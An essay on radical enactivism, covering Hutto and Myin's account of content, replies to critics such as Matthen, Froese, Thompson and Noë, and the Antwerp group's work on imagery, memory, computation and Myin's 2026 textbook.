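Hutto and Myin do not reject content altogether, because people make claims that are true or false, and the claim that basic minds have no content is one of them. In *Evolving Enactivism* (2017), they try to explain how creatures that start without content come to have it.

Thompson (2018) explains in *Evolving Enactivism*, a review of that book, that the theory starts from what Hutto and Myin call ur-intentionality. Philosophers use "intentionality" for the way a mental state is directed at something, and the prefix "ur-" marks this as the original form. The frog has it when it targets a fly without representing it as a fly or as anything else. Much of human cognition is also of this kind, and so is the earliest social life. People can copy each other and follow each other's attention without describing what they are copying or attending to.

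Content arises when people who can do this also have public symbols and shared norms for using them. The practices that matter most are those of making claims, in which a person has to represent things as being a certain way, whatever anyone else might say about them. Suppose one person in a meeting raises an arm to stretch it and another does so to agree that animals have languages. The movements may be identical, but only the person who is agreeing can be right or wrong. According to REC, the difference comes from the practice of voting and the voter's history of learning such practices, not from an extra component in the brain.

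The theory has to explain how the two kinds of cognition work together. The philosopher Martin Weichold raised the case of someone walking to a theatre. Her walking looks like the work of a basic mind, yet she is also acting on an intention with content, so two minds seem to be operating in one action. Myin answers that there is only one mind. "Basic" and "content-involving" describe activities, and a person's abilities can become content-involving as she learns to use them in new settings. A toddler who copies a chess player's movements isn't playing chess, but nobody thinks the player needs a separate chess mind to guide her hand.

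This answers the charge that REC divides the person in two, but it doesn't explain how a particular belief affects a particular perception. For example, a shape you know to be a lemon may look yellower than another shape would. In an Antwerp project, Myin proposed to explain such effects by attention and attunement to regularities, without assuming that perception describes anything.

Hutto and Myin say that the development from basic minds to minds with content has a kink but no gap, meaning that ordinary evolution and learning led to something different in kind. *From Deed to Word* (2019), a paper on the book, objects that making claims only extends action further and is therefore not different in kind. Myin answers that a continuous process can have a categorically new result. Builders can use the same stone and similar methods for a house and a cathedral, but a cathedral makes activities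 possible that a house does not. This defends the kink well enough, although it doesn't explain how anyone made the first claim.

### Matthen on learning and Froese on the living body

Mohan Matthen, who defends a theory of content based on biological function, agreed that covariance isn't content. But in his *Critical Notice of Hutto and Myin Radicalizing Enactivism* he denied that theories like his therefore need a richer kind of information. Suppose Sally believes that it is raining and that if it is raining, the match is off. We expect her to conclude that the match is off. Covariance doesn't explain this, because two states could each covary with something and never affect each other. According to Matthen, Sally draws the conclusion because she is built so that her states interact in ways that suit the information they carry, and states have content because they belong to a system organised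 in this way. He thinks the visual system is organised like this too, with some cells, for example, responding to lines and circles and others responding only if these are arranged as a face.

This is a serious proposal, and it avoids the demand for contentful information in nature. A defender of REC could reply that a system may behave as if its states had meaning when they have none, as a pocket calculator arguably does. Matthen would then have to explain why the right organisation gives an animal states that are true or false rather than merely useful.

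His points about learning are harder for REC to answer. The sea hare, a marine animal with only about 20,000 neurons, can learn to withdraw its gill in response to a new signal. What it has learned lasts after the training ends, so it isn't an interaction with the environment. Matthen calls it a stored representation of a regularity. He also describes a dog that expects its food at five. If the food is late, the dog sits by its bowl, whines, bothers its owner and slobbers. One learned association controls all of this, which suggests to Matthen that the dog has a separate representation it can use in several ways. Brooks's robots store nothing, so they are a poor model for animals that learn.

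Myin holds that learning changes what an animal is ready to do without giving it a description of anything. This works for the sea hare, where the change affects a single response. It is less satisfying for the dog, since a defender of REC still has to explain why so many different responses change together. Matthen also thought that the chapter on consciousness, the book's original subject, left the hard problem of consciousness untouched. He pointed out that it is as hard to see why a brain together with its surroundings should feel like something as why a brain alone should. No separate reply to him by Hutto and Myin has been found, although much of their 2017 book answers critics of the first book.

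Tom Froese already agreed with Hutto and Myin about representations, but he complained that their first book didn't explain what an organism, an interest or a skill is. Like Thompson, Froese starts from the self-maintenance of living things, which he calls autopoiesis. On this view, the body and its surroundings can't be equal partners, because only the body makes itself and can die, which is why things can matter to it. Froese argued that evolution can't supply the missing explanation, because past natural selection can't explain how an organism manages to respond now. He also noticed that Hutto and Myin write about robots and insects in much the same terms, although nothing matters to a robot.

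Froese has found a real gap in REC. REC relies on the idea that animals respond to what affects their interests, but a history of selection explains how an animal came to have its responses better than it explains why anything matters to it. In *REC: Just Radical Enough*, Myin and Hutto (2015) answered critics who found the view too radical and critics who found it not radical enough. Froese, who had called several of their choices conservative, belongs with the second group, though the paper's abstract doesn't name any critics. *REC: Revolution Effected by Clarification* gives a more conciliatory answer, presenting REC as a programme for strengthening and uniting the existing kinds of enactivism rather than as one more kind. On that view, REC could take over the biology of self-maintenance, as Froese wanted, provided that defenders of that biology stopped saying that bacteria interpret things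 or create meaning.

### Thompson and Noë on experience without content

Thompson thought the second book contained a proposal for a theory but not yet a theory. He wrote that Hutto and Myin state that social practices produce content, but then go back to answering critics and make little use of existing research on culture and cognition. He also asked how public symbols could have arisen if nobody already had mental contents. This is a fair question. Hutto and Myin point to imitation and shared attention, which may explain how people came to coordinate their behaviour but leave much unexplained about how they came to use sentences that can be false.

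Thompson's other main objection concerns the word "content". Phenomenologists use it for the way an object appears to someone, including what makes it relevant to her. A chair can look like something to sit on or something to climb on, depending on what you need and can do. Thompson argued that this kind of content is relational, in that it depends on both the agent and the object, and isn't a description in the head that could match or fail to match the chair. Hutto and Myin give no argument that basic minds lack it. They had considered this usage and rejected it as likely to cause confusion, because most analytic philosophers take content to involve conditions of correctness. That is a reason to choose a different word, but it doesn't tell us whether a fly appears to a frog in some particular way.

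No reply to Thompson has turned up, but two later papers bear on how much depends on definitions. In *Much ado about nothing?* (2018), Hutto and Myin answered Mark Rowlands, who had argued that there is no non-arbitrary fact about what counts as a mental representation. They conceded that the general question is pointless, but argued that it becomes a real one once people agree on a specific notion. They use the traditional notion, on which a representation presents its object under one description and not another. In *Deflating Deflationism about Mental Representation* (2020), Myin and Hutto discussed theorists for whom talk of representations may be just convenient labelling. Neither paper is directed at a view like Thompson's, on which content is real and important but isn't representational.

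Noë made the most severe charge, that REC reduces animals to mechanisms and eliminates the minds of creatures without language. He sees the main problem about the mind as presence, the fact that the world shows up for us at all. In the 2013 book, Hutto and Myin say that perceptual experience isn't true or false, accurate or inaccurate, but that it can prompt beliefs that are. Noë compared this with Descartes's view that perception begins with sensations, which people then use to make judgements about the world. He argued that on such a view, an animal that hears a predator doesn't find anything out.

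Noë also found a gap in the reasoning. Hutto and Myin argue that nothing inside an animal represents a sunset, and conclude that its experience of the sunset has no content. This follows only if experiencing a sunset requires a representation of it in the head, an assumption that enactivists reject. Noë thought it was a mistake to treat even language as mainly representational, since speaking is as bodily an activity as dancing. Myin and Hutto had written in a 2015 paper, which Noë quotes, that not all uses of language involve representational content, but he didn't think this went far enough.

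Hutto and Myin replied in the same issue with *Re-affirming experience, presence, and the world*. They rejected the claim that they deny experience, presence or the world, and compared REC with Noë's own theory. Their 2013 book partly supports them, because in it they say that basic perception is directed at the world and can have a felt quality. Noë knew this, but thought the directedness they allowed was too minimal to count as an encounter with anything.

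Noë's point about the gap is good, but Hutto and Myin can reach their conclusion another way. They argue that if an animal's experience can be accurate or inaccurate, something in nature must make it so, wherever the experience is located, and that covariance and biological function cannot. Noë replies that there is no Hard Problem of Content. He would drop the word "content", and he doubts that explanations like those of physics and chemistry will ever account for presence, but he thinks other kinds of understanding are worth having. Hutto and Myin can't give this reply, because their case against content in basic minds depends on the demand for a naturalistic explanation.

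## The Antwerp research group and Myin's later work, to 2026

Hutto and Myin's first book was mainly about perception and similar basic abilities. It did little to explain how people can think about things that aren't in front of them without using inner representations, as when they remember last summer, picture a new kitchen or work out a sum. Myin took up this problem mostly with doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers at the Centre for Philosophical Psychology in Antwerp.

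### The people and their projects

Jan Degenaar, who wrote the thesis *Perceptual engagement* (2012), came to the study of consciousness from biology. As a master's student he had studied binocular rivalry, in which each eye receives a different picture and the person sees the two in alternation. He concluded that even a perfect study of this kind would show only which brain activity accompanied which picture, not why one pattern of activity goes with seeing a house and another with seeing a face.

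Degenaar looked for an explanation in the sensorimotor theory, and wore glasses that swap left and right to see how his experience would change. Someone who adapts to such glasses may again see objects on the correct side, although her eyes still receive a reversed image. Where light falls on the retina therefore can't by itself explain where things seem to be. He wrote the thesis for the universities of Groningen and Antwerp, with Myin as one of his supervisors and O'Regan on the reading committee. He was more cautious than some sensorimotor theorists. Noë had written that perceiving is a way of acting, whereas Degenaar held that experience depends on action but does not consist of it.

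Other members of the group applied the approach to new subjects, according to the University of Antwerp's list of Myin's projects. Zuzanna Rucinska wanted to explain pretend play by a child's dealings with objects and other players, even when the play seems to require a representation, as when a child holds a banana to her ear as a telephone. In a later project on virtual reality, she proposed that people become immersed because their bodies anticipate possible actions there. Ludger van Dijk asked whether thinking, too, could happen without representations. He started from affordances, J. J. Gibson's word for the possibilities for action that things offer, and planned to study thinking in scientific practice.

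Victor Loughlin first examined how well enactivism supports the idea that consciousness extends into the environment. In a second project, he used Wittgenstein's philosophy to reject both that idea and its opposite. He argued that a word like "thinking" describes what people do in a distinctive way, and doesn't name a process in the brain or anywhere else. If he is right, much of enactivism answers a misguided question.

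Myin also supervised projects outside philosophy of mind. One is about whether musicians can learn to improvise through movement, and another is about composing for the modern guitar with techniques from Renaissance and Baroque instruments. In a project on peripheral vision, the researchers aimed to make images that people can recognise only from the corner of the eye. Since 2021 he has been involved in a European training network on rehabilitation after conditions such as stroke.

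### Thinking about what isn't there

Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio named the main objection to this programme in 1994, when they called certain problems "representation-hungry". Some of these problems concern absent things, and others concern things that are abstract, in the sense that they belong together but have little physically in common. *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge* (2026), by Marco Facchin, a later member of the Antwerp group, gives as examples tomorrow morning's coffee, which sends no signal to anyone today, and the pope's belongings. The pope's ring and robes look quite different, and nothing in their appearance reveals who owns them. Clark and Toribio accepted that a simple robot can steer by what it senses, but a person who plans tomorrow's coffee seems to need something inside her that stands for it.

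In *Representation-hunger reconsidered* (2014), Degenaar and Myin asked whether the absence of a thing alone makes a representation necessary. They left open whether there are other reasons to believe in representations.

They begin with a woman who has to walk around a sideboard to cross her hallway. One day the sideboard is gone, but because the lights are off or she is distracted, she walks the same curve as before. Whether her walking involved a representation of the sideboard or was only a trained response to the hallway, it is still the same kind of behaviour. Removing the sideboard changes the hallway but not her ability, so its absence can't be what makes her behaviour representational.

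Degenaar and Myin admit that this is a contrived case, because people normally avoid sideboards that are there. They therefore turn to visual imagery, where the object is usually absent. Many of the brain areas involved in seeing are also involved in imagining. People who imagine an object tend to make the eye movements they would make if looking at it, and making random eye movements disrupts the image. This suggests that imagining something partly re-enacts seeing it. If seeing is building a representation, then imagining reactivates one. But if seeing is a skilled exploration of the surroundings, imagining can be a partial and mostly hidden repeat of that exploration without the object. The object's absence doesn't show which account of imagining is right, because that depends on which theory of seeing is correct.

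Imagining still differs from perceiving, and people usually know when they are only imagining. Degenaar and Myin explain this by bodiliness and grabbiness, which imagining, like remembering, mostly lacks. People can also imagine things at will, but anyone who thinks this requires representations would need a separate argument.

They reach the same conclusion about abstract things. Clark had reasoned that to treat very different things alike, a system must first convert them into a common inner item. Yet an ordinary chair also sends very different light to the eye from the front, from above and at dusk. If a person can respond to all these views as one chair without such an item, variety alone doesn't create a need for one.

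The argument is sound, I think most readers would agree, as long as one remembers how little it is meant to establish.

It moves the dispute back to perception, where Myin relies on the Hard Problem of Content, and it doesn't explain how anyone plans or remembers without representations. One of Clark and Toribio's own examples is harder for REC to explain than the sideboard. In fights between macaques, support from a high-ranking female is often decisive, and she tends to support monkeys who groom her. Monkeys who have seen the grooming avoid picking fights with the groomer, even long afterwards. Unlike the woman in the hallway, they aren't repeating a practised movement. A defender of REC can say that seeing the grooming changed how they respond to that rival, but this needs to be worked out in detail before it can compete with an explanation that appeals to stored knowledge.

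Facchin thinks that Degenaar and Myin misread the objection. Clark and Toribio didn't claim that representations were strictly necessary, and they allowed that an unexpected explanation without them might turn up. They complained that nobody had supplied one, and that critics of representation were generalising from robots. Facchin is right about the 1994 paper, but other writers did make the stronger claim. Degenaar and Myin quote Robert Wilson and Lucia Foglia, who wrote in 2011 that theories without representations face "insuperable difficulties". Facchin himself answers the challenge by arguing that it rests on a false assumption, that the information people need is generally missing from their surroundings.

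### Memory and mathematics

Myin wrote "The extent of memory" (2015) with Karim Zahidi, whom Degenaar remembers from lunchtime discussions at the centre. Its subtitle, "From extended to extensive mind", refers to a distinction from Hutto and Myin's first book. Clark and David Chalmers had argued in 1998 that a notebook can be part of the mind of a man with a failing memory, if he relies on it as others rely on what they remember. On this extended view, a mind is normally in the head and sometimes extends beyond it. Hutto and Myin call minds extensive because they think mental activity involves the surroundings from the start. They don't believe that remembering normally consists in consulting an inner store, so they don't see the notebook as a substitute for one.

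In "The Is and Oughts of Remembering" (2022), Myin and van Dijk approached memory through the blame people can receive for forgetting. If a friend forgets your birthday, you may reproach her, because what people remember shows what they value. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, theories that treat memory as storing and retrieving content neglect the practices people need for telling the truth about their past. Myin and van Dijk regard all remembering as something people do, and its most sophisticated forms as something people do together, under shared standards. When two sisters disagree about which summer they went to the coast, they may ask their mother or look for a photograph. REC is compatible with one of them being wrong, because both are making claims within a practice of checking such claims.

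Someone who believes in stored memories can agree with all of this and still object that the standards explain when a memory counts as correct or a lapse as blameworthy, but not what the trip changed in each sister that lets her talk about it years later. Myin already faced this problem about traces with dreams and animal learning, and it is more pressing here because memories can be so detailed.

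Mathematics is the most difficult case for the programme. The abstract of an Antwerp project called "Getting real about words and numbers" describes language and mathematics as the greatest challenge to the enactive approach, and proposes to show how they can arise from active engagement with other people. Myin had already published a paper on direct perception in mathematics in 2002. An account of this kind might begin with a child who learns to recite "one, two, three" while touching a block at each word, and who only later understands what the words are for. This is a plausible account of learning, but a theory based on shared practices also needs to explain why three and five make eight whether or not anybody has ever counted.

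### Do brains compute?

In the project "Computation Reconsidered", Myin proposed that computation is primarily an activity of people that involves things in the world, such as multiplying two large numbers on paper, and he questioned whether it also goes on inside the brain. History gives the proposal some support. "Computer" was a job title before it was the name of a machine, and Alan Turing modelled the abstract computing machine he described in 1936 on a person working with pencil and paper.

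Hutto, Myin, Anco Peeters and Farid Zahnoun developed the idea in a 2018 chapter, "The cognitive basis of computation". They ask how computation might depend on cognition, whereas cognitive scientists usually explain cognition by computation. For example, the mark "7" on a page is a seven because people use it as one. If computing always requires meaningful symbols, a brain can compute only if its states have meanings, which raises the Hard Problem of Content again.

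Some philosophers instead define computation as the transformation of states according to a rule, whatever the states mean and whatever they are made of. A brain could then compute without containing any content, which in that respect would be compatible with REC. It is hard to keep such definitions from including too much, since one can describe even a falling stone as following a rule. Defenders of computation also point to the success of computational models in predicting behaviour. This success isn't conclusive, because a computer model can predict rain although clouds don't calculate anything. But brains, unlike clouds, evolved to control behaviour, so it is more plausible that a brain works like its model.

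Several members of the group have turned to predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects itself when the prediction fails. Thomas van Es tried to combine it with the sensorimotor theory by explaining the representations in predictive processing as sensorimotor activity. He planned to analyse why if the attempt failed. In a 2017 commentary, Myin had argued that enactivism is incompatible with even a weak form of representationalism, so he would not have accepted a combination that kept the representations.

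Zahnoun thinks predictive processing leaves it unclear how a neuron or group of neurons could have a meaning, and how that meaning could affect what the neurons do. He wants to replace prediction with a biological notion of anticipation that involves no content, and plans to study it partly through laboratory work on microbes. He may have in mind something like the behaviour of some gut bacteria, which usually meet one sugar before another as they travel through the gut, and switch on genes for digesting the second when they detect the first. Evolution explains this without any forecast inside the bacterium. It is much less certain whether the same approach can cover a brain that learns new regularities within minutes.

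Facchin is friendlier to predictive processing and hopes to use it in a theory of the whole mind that doesn't appeal to representations. In his project, which began in November 2023, he also tries to explain why representations seem indispensable. He suspects that people interpret brains using the same habits they use to understand one another.

### Identity, habit and generality

Myin and Zahnoun returned to consciousness in "Reincarnating the identity theory" (2018). In the 1950s, U. T. Place and J. J. C. Smart had proposed that sensations are brain processes, much as lightning is an electrical discharge. Once you accept that lightning is the discharge, you don't ask how the discharge produces lightning. Myin and Zahnoun keep this reasoning but identify experiences with interactions between an organism and its surroundings. Myin had already shown his distrust of the older version in a 2007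 commentary on Ned Block. Block thought that people experience more than they can report, and Myin objected to the assumption that some kind of processing in the cortex must be conscious.

The change has advantages. An octopus and a person have very different brains, which is a traditional reason for denying that pain is one type of brain process, but they may have more in common in how they protect an injury. The change also makes some identities easier to understand, such as the one between feeling a sponge's softness and pressing it. But saying that two things are identical gives no reason to believe it. Loughlin's objection also applies, since he thinks the mind isn't a process of either kind.

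Two papers from 2025 on Myin's PhilPeople page address narrower questions. "Habit in context" discusses enactivists and others who have proposed habit as a model for much or all of cognition. It argues that habit works better as a picture that changes how we think about the mind than as a general principle that explains it. This is a sensible limit on enactivist ambitions. It also applies to the example of the woman in the hallway, since calling her curved path a habit doesn't explain how she manages to follow it.

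"The generality problem of perception" belongs to the debate over whether perceptual experience has content. Relationalists, who hold that perceiving a thing is standing in a direct relation to it, have used the problem to argue against content. The problem is roughly that a description like "red and round" fits countless tomatoes, while you see one particular tomato in its exact shade. Defenders of content can answer that some contents are more like pointing than describing, as when someone says "that one". Radical enactivists also deny that perception has content, but their main reason is the Hard Problem of Content, which doesn't depend on the generality problem.

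### Two textbooks

Myin's first textbook was the Dutch-language *Wat maakt de mens?* ("What makes the human?"; Poortier, Myin and Verbeek, 2022). It introduces students to philosophical ideas about human beings, with extracts from original texts. The chapters run from the experience of having a body to the blurring of boundaries between people, animals and machines. One chapter discusses the comparison of the brain with a computer, including things that people can do and computers can't. The next presents embodied, embedded, extended and enactive theories of cognition, and reprints part of a 2005 paper by O'Regan, Myin and Noë.

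The jointly written introduction opens with LaMDA, a Google language model. In June 2022 the engineer Blake Lemoine published a conversation in which LaMDA produced statements about a fear of being turned off, and he took this as evidence of consciousness. Poortier and colleagues use the case to distinguish what an observer can establish from what a person experiences. A person who fails an online test meant to tell people from robots still experiences themselves as human. Poortier and colleagues think neither point of view is enough, and that the question of what makes someone human stays open. They also warn that a strict definition, such as "rational animal", can serve to exclude people who don't fit it. In December 2022 Myin discussed AI and immersive technology in a podcast interview, but the published notes list only the topics, not his views.

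By then he was working on a textbook of his own. The university and the Research Foundation – Flanders supported a sabbatical from September 2023 to February 2024 so that he could finish it, and MIT Press published the electronic edition on 19 May 2026. *Of a Different Mind* (Myin, 2026) is a 336-page introduction to the philosophy of mind and psychology for undergraduates, and it treats action rather than thought as the most fundamental thing a mind does. The publisher describes it as a thorough introduction to standard analytic philosophy of mind alongside the action-based theories, with a good deal of history.

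Myin adds a fifth kind of theory to the four in the Dutch book, on which minds are enculturated, or shaped by the practices in which people grow up. This fits with REC, which gives such practices an important role in explaining content. The description also calls the book pluralist, a change of tone from two books that set out to show that a widely held view can't be right. The change needn't mean that Myin has softened his position, since an author can explain a view fairly in a textbook without accepting it.

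Putting action before thought creates a problem, because many philosophers distinguish an action, such as raising an arm to vote, from a mere twitch by what the person thinks and wants. If action depends on intention in this way, thought seems to come first. Hutto and Myin's notion of ur-intentionality suggests an answer, since an animal can have it without any intention with content. That would explain a frog snapping at a fly more easily than a person raising an arm to vote.

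No independent review of the book has turned up. Its New Zealand page includes praise from Evan Thompson and Anthony Chemero, but both are writing about *Radicalizing Enactivism*.
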